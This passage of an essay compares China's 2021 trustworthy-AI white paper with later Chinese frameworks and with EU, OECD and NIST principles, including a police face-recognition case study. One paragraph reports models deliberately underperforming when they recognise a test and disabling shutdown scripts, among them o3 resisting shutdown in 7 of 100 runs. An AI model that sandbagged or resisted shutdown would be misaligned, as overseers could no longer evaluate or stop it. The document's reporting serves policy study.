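| Reliable and controllable | Simulated attacks before release; limits on what agents may do |
| Transparent and explainable | In mines, explanations plus a second check against experts' safety rules |
| Data protection | Screening of training data; answers limited by each user's access rights |
| Clear responsibility | Hidden watermarks that identify the model version and the user |
| Diversity and inclusiveness | Adjustments to banks' risk models to balance how they assess different groups |

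Fairness now gets the thinnest practical treatment, mostly in a passage about banks. Newer problems such as invented facts, emotional dependence on chatbots, and agents with too many permissions get much more space. The 2021 white paper's basic approach has lasted better than its list of characteristics. Companies are still expected to build safety into each stage of a product's life, and industry is still expected to agree on tests.

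CAICT has also returned to public commitments, which it and JD had considered insufficient in 2021. In December 2024 AIIA published a set of AI safety commitments, and 22 companies had signed by January 2026. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed 43 examples of how they were keeping the commitments, such as the make-up of their safety teams and their methods for simulated attacks. These disclosures are more informative than a mission statement, but CAICT suggests further testing to verify them, which implies that nobody had fully checked them.

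In 2024 CAICT recommended that companies use insurance for risks that could be expensive but would do little harm to society. This is narrower than a general insurance scheme for AI. The limit is sensible because a payout can replace lost money more easily than it can repair public trust.

### Legislation and MIIT's own rules

China has mostly legislated for one kind of AI service at a time. The CAC's binding rules cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-generated content. By November 2024, companies had filed nearly 2,500 deep synthesis algorithms and 252 generative AI products with the authorities, according to CAICT. In July 2024, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a supervision system for AI safety. CAICT's 2026 report lists draft CAC measures on human-like AI services, the first systematic rules for AI companions.

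In 2022, Sheehan suggested that policy documents on trustworthy AI from MIIT's own leadership would be a strong sign that CAICT's approach was gaining momentum. MIIT has since become more active, but has used terms other than "trustworthy AI". In July 2025, its technical committee on AI published a guide to standards for "safety governance" in industry and information technology. In August, MIIT and other departments released draft measures on AI ethics. The science ministry had led the early push for ethics reviews, but Sheehan reports that MIIT took the lead when these became a regulation. Sheehan dates the final version of the measures to 2025, but CAICT still listed only the draft in January 2026.

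CAICT's parent ministry has taken over much of the approach to ethics as well as the testing, which gives CAICT more chances to put its methods into official standards. The white paper may not have caused this change, which could equally have come from the 2023 reorganisation of the science ministry.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The phrase "trustworthy AI" reappeared in September 2025 in a more prominent document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. The framework came from two bodies under the CAC: TC260, which writes cybersecurity standards, and the national computer emergency response centre. It is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, expected it to shape technical standards and possibly regulation. The framework sorts risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety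 Governance Framework 2.0* explains. The level depends on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely.

An appendix to TC260's framework sets out "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI". The first is human control at critical stages, so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". The framework also proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, similar to the shutdown button in the 2021 white paper. But CAICT and JD mainly wanted operators to be able to take over from a faulty product, whereas TC260 also worries about AI that might compete with humanity for control.

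*Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the appendix also requires value alignment. The white paper had dropped this requirement from JD's earlier scheme, but JD probably had little influence on its return, since alignment was a standard topic in AI safety by 2025. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, told China Daily that China was "responding to consensus concepts such as trustworthy AI", referring to an international consensus rather than to CAICT's influence.

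TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two of the organisations that drafted it, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's centre for data and technology support, and mentions research institutes and companies without naming them. CAICT may have been among them. Version 3.0 keeps an appendix on trustworthy AI, which is two pages long in Chinese, compared with nine for an appendix on agents. It also has a section on sandboxes and recommends that regulators use them to give new technology room for mistakes.

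The testing arrangements are the closest match to the white paper's proposals. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said that the framework combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). This improves on a system of certificates alone, because regulators can check the assessors' work. But sandboxes and outside testing were common ideas in regulation well before 2021, so the similarity is weak evidence that TC260 borrowed them from CAICT and JD.

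Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's centre, told Chinese state media that China lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails.

Models may also make testing harder. TC260 warns that some have performed worse on purpose after recognising a test, and that others have altered or disabled the script meant to shut them down. CAICT cites a Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it. Shutdown buttons and third-party tests, two of the white paper's main safeguards, become less reliable if a system can work around them. CAICT's suggestions include disguising tests as routine work and misleading a model about whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use.

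## How it compares with European, American and OECD frameworks

The European Union and the OECD published similar lists before the white paper. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, set out seven requirements. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted five principles a month later and revised them in 2024. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) listed seven characteristics in its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The table uses the OECD's current wording, as given in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix*.

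| White paper (2021) | EU guidelines (2019) | OECD principles (2019, revised 2024) | NIST framework (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable and controllable | Technical robustness and safety; the "oversight" in "human agency and oversight" | Robustness, security and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Transparent and explainable | Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Explainable and interpretable; the "transparent" in "accountable and transparent" |
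| Data protection | Privacy and data governance | Privacy, as part of the principle on human rights | Privacy-enhanced |
| Clear responsibility | Accountability | Accountability | The "accountable" in "accountable and transparent" |
| Diversity and inclusiveness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness, as part of the principle on human rights | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| No counterpart | Societal and environmental well-being; the "human agency" in "human agency and oversight" | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values | None |

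### Differences between the lists

All seven NIST characteristics fit under the white paper's five headings, and both lists lack the items on AI's effects on society that appear in the EU and OECD lists. Since the American list has the same gaps, the intended readers probably explain them better than the white paper's Chinese origin does. NIST and CAICT both wrote mainly for organisations that build or use AI, and they chose qualities that those organisations can check in a system. A bank can measure how often its loan model makes mistakes, but it has no test for whether the model is good for democracy.

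The EU's "human agency" differs from the white paper's controllability, which is mostly about the operator's control of the system. Suppose a city uses AI to decide who gets housing benefit. The system is controllable if an official can overrule it or switch it off, but that does little for a claimant who can't understand or challenge the decision. Under the EU guidelines, AI should help people make informed decisions and support their fundamental rights, and accessible redress must be available when something goes wrong. The Chinese framework covers some of this under "clear responsibility", where Wang's slides mention users' rights and compensation.

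The sharpest apparent contrast with China is the OECD's reference to human rights and democratic values, which CAICT and JD left out of their list. In 2019 the phrase appeared in the text of an OECD principle headed only "human-centred values and fairness". China is not an OECD member, but it had accepted the same language two years before the white paper through the G20, whose ministers endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's in June 2019, including respect for "human rights and democratic values". The endorsement committed China to little, since nobody enforces the G20 principles.

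CAICT and JD offer no procedure for handling conflicts between requirements. Under the EU guidelines, developers should document each trade-off and their reasons for it, someone should be accountable for the decision, and a project should not go ahead in its current form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. NIST also expects organisations to resolve trade-offs openly and justify them. Neither framework ranks the requirements, but an auditor can at least ask to see the reasons for a trade-off.

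### Legal force and current status

None of the four lists is legally binding. At least 47 countries adhere to the OECD principles, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission, but their commitment is political.

NIST's framework is also voluntary for companies. Congress asked for it in a 2020 law, so it did not depend on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. That July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Such a revision could keep all seven headings but change the advice under them, most obviously the advice on fairness.

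The EU has gone furthest in turning its list into law. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, refers to the seven requirements and backs many of them with binding rules. The act bans some uses of AI and regulates others as "high-risk", including recruitment and credit scoring. Most of the act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the high-risk rules shortly before they were due to start. Lawmakers cite late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July. The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026.

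The standards for the EU's AI Act are meant to turn words like "robust" into something an assessor can check, which is much of what CAICT and JD wanted from Chinese industry. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first standard for the act, on quality management, in October 2026. CAICT had been issuing certificates for almost five years by then. But a CAICT certificate is voluntary, while a company that follows an official EU standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the act.

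Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the July changes to the act "more cosmetic than real" and thinks its requirements for high-risk systems are still too strict. At least one change has substance, though, because it eases the conflict between data protection and testing for bias, a conflict the white paper did not resolve. The act already let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The amendment extends this to the organisations that use those systems and to other kinds of AI. They may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, won't work, and they must restrict access to it, not share it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

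### The case for convergence

Sheehan argued in MacroPolo in August 2021 that the white paper's definition of trustworthy AI largely matched international ones. Sheehan found that the paper's five characteristics aligned closely with the OECD's principles and almost exactly with the consulting firm Deloitte's 2020 framework.

Under Deloitte's six-part framework, AI should be fair and impartial, robust and reliable, respectful of privacy, safe and secure, responsible and accountable, and transparent and explainable. Merging "robust and reliable" with "safe and secure" makes the list very close to the Chinese one. CAICT and JD probably didn't copy it, since AIIA's pledge already had the same five characteristics in May 2019. The EU guidelines are a more likely influence because they came out seven weeks before the pledge, and a public draft had been available since December 2018. Deloitte sells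 advice to companies, and its list, like the white paper's, covers what a company would want to check before releasing a product.

Sheehan also saw the white paper's long review of foreign initiatives as evidence that debates abroad reach Chinese policymakers. Direct American criticism of China's use of AI often achieves nothing, but Chinese policy researchers read general foreign debates about surveillance or privacy and sometimes use the arguments. Sheehan did not expect this to stop the worst human rights abuses.

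This is good evidence that the White Paper was written with knowledge of the foreign literature and sorts the problems in a similar way. It can't show that Chinese and European officials would reach the same decision about a particular system, because two governments can agree that AI should be "safe" but disagree about which harms that covers.

### The case for divergence

In July 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, objected to a growing belief among Western researchers, including Sheehan, that Chinese views on AI safety were moving closer to their own. Colville supported dialogue on catastrophic risks but argued that "safety" in Chinese policy also covers political control of information. The Chinese word, 安全, can mean either "safety" or "security".

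Colville's main evidence is a set of standards for generative AI that the CAC released in March 2025. Developers must write at least 2,000 test questions, update them at least once a month, and guard against 31 main risks. Some of these risks would be familiar elsewhere, but violations of "core socialist values" come first, including "undermining national unity and social stability". One set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that signed AIIA's safety commitments in December 2024 contributed to the standards.

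Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and described the government's efforts to protect minority cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some programmes but added praise for government initiatives. The test was small and included no Western chatbots for comparison. But Colville reached DeepSeek's model through another company's service, which suggests that the behaviour comes from the model's training and not just from a filter in DeepSeek's app.

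The standards are strong evidence of what the CAC requires of chatbots, but weaker evidence about the white paper, which CAICT and JD wrote four years earlier with narrower systems in mind. Political censorship also has little to do with whether a driverless car recognises a pedestrian, and Chinese and European engineers may well agree on that kind of safety. However, CAICT's own benchmark for large models tests for official political red lines, which are not among the white paper's five characteristics.

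Two academic studies support parts of Colville's case. In *AI and Ethics*, Pascale Fung and Hubert Etienne compared the EU guidelines with principles from China's national AI governance committee and concluded that similar-looking principles can have different meanings and serve different goals. In *The Information Society*, Huw Roberts and colleagues found that China's AI strategy mainly promoted innovation, with a newer emphasis on "common prosperity", while the EU's centred on fundamental rights. Both studies interpret policy documents, so they are better evidence of governments' stated aims than of what their assessors do.

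### A test case: police face recognition

Suppose police install cameras in a shopping mall to look for people on a watch list, and the developers do everything that CAICT and JD could ask of them:

- Patterned glasses don't fool the cameras, and an operator can shut the system down with one button.
- Signs tell shoppers that the system is running, and officers can see which photo produced each match.
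- The system deletes the data of everyone who doesn't match within a second.
- Logs record who added each person to the list and who acted on each alert.
- Error rates are equal across ethnic groups, ages and sexes.

This system could meet all five characteristics and still make mistakes. If it scans 100,000 shoppers a day and wrongly matches one in 10,000, it raises ten false alarms a day. If two people on the list also visit the mall one day and the system finds both, ten of that day's twelve alerts are wrong.

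The bigger problem is that the technical tests don't cover who is on the list. If police replaced the murder suspects with the organisers of a peaceful protest, the system would score just as well on every test, and a more accurate system would find more of the organisers. The White Paper does put ethics and law above the five characteristics, and AIIA's pledge requires data collection to be lawful and legitimate. Someone could reasonably argue that a list of protesters is not legitimate, but an engineer can't settle that by testing the cameras, and the requirement to be lawful doesn't prevent the search if the law allows it.

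EU law regulates AI first by how it is used. The AI Act bans police from using AI to identify people remotely and in real time in publicly accessible spaces. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes a similar case in which police use face-recognition cameras in a shopping mall to look for wanted people. The ban applies even if the system is highly accurate and protects privacy well.

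The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains the three exceptions. Police may search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may try to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific, imminent threat to someone's life or safety. They may look for a suspect in certain serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The exceptions apply only in countries that have passed a law allowing them. Police must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system, and get approval for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which would catch many of the ten false alarms.

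The same cameras could therefore be illegal when police use them to look for shoplifters and legal when police use them to look for a kidnapped child. The five characteristics can't be used to distinguish between these uses because they describe the system, which is the same in both cases.

A fair comparison with the European law should include Chinese law as well as the white paper. China's Personal Information Protection Law, passed a month after the white paper, allows identification equipment in public places where public security requires it. Operators must put up clear signs and may not use the images for other purposes without separate consent. But the article on such equipment doesn't limit searches to listed crimes or require a court's approval. A broad reading of "public security" could allow searches for the protest organisers.

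The European ban also has gaps. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the act treats searches of recorded footage separately from live identification. Police can't avoid the ban by adding a short artificial delay, but searching old recordings is classed as high-risk rather than prohibited. After the 2026 changes, the high-risk rules for these searches won't apply until December 2027. Until then, data-protection and national law govern them. The ban also doesn't cover a mall that uses face recognition for its own security rather than on behalf of the police.

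### The missing red lines

The EU's 2019 guidelines would not have stopped the cameras either. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the EU expert group, and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, the proposed red lines included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic identification by face recognition, and AI systems that hide that they are AI.

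Industry representatives pushed to remove the term, and the final text contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". Of the 52 experts, 26 came from companies or their lobby groups and four were ethics specialists. Metzinger (2019) noted in *AI at the service of society* that no non-negotiable red lines remained. He called this kind of process ethics washing, because a long ethics debate can delay binding law, but he still considered the guidelines the best of their kind in the world.

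Binding law followed the guidelines, but the first bans took effect only in February 2025, almost six years later. The European Commission's *AI Act* now lists nine prohibited practices. The newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

Metzinger and Bergmann's four proposals had mixed results. The act bans social scoring and, with the exceptions described above, live face recognition by police. The European Parliament had supported a full ban on live face recognition by police in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*. A disclosure rule covers AI systems that hide what they are, and developers must generally make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. The act does not cover military AI.

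A year after the first bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that no authority had announced any enforcement action under them.
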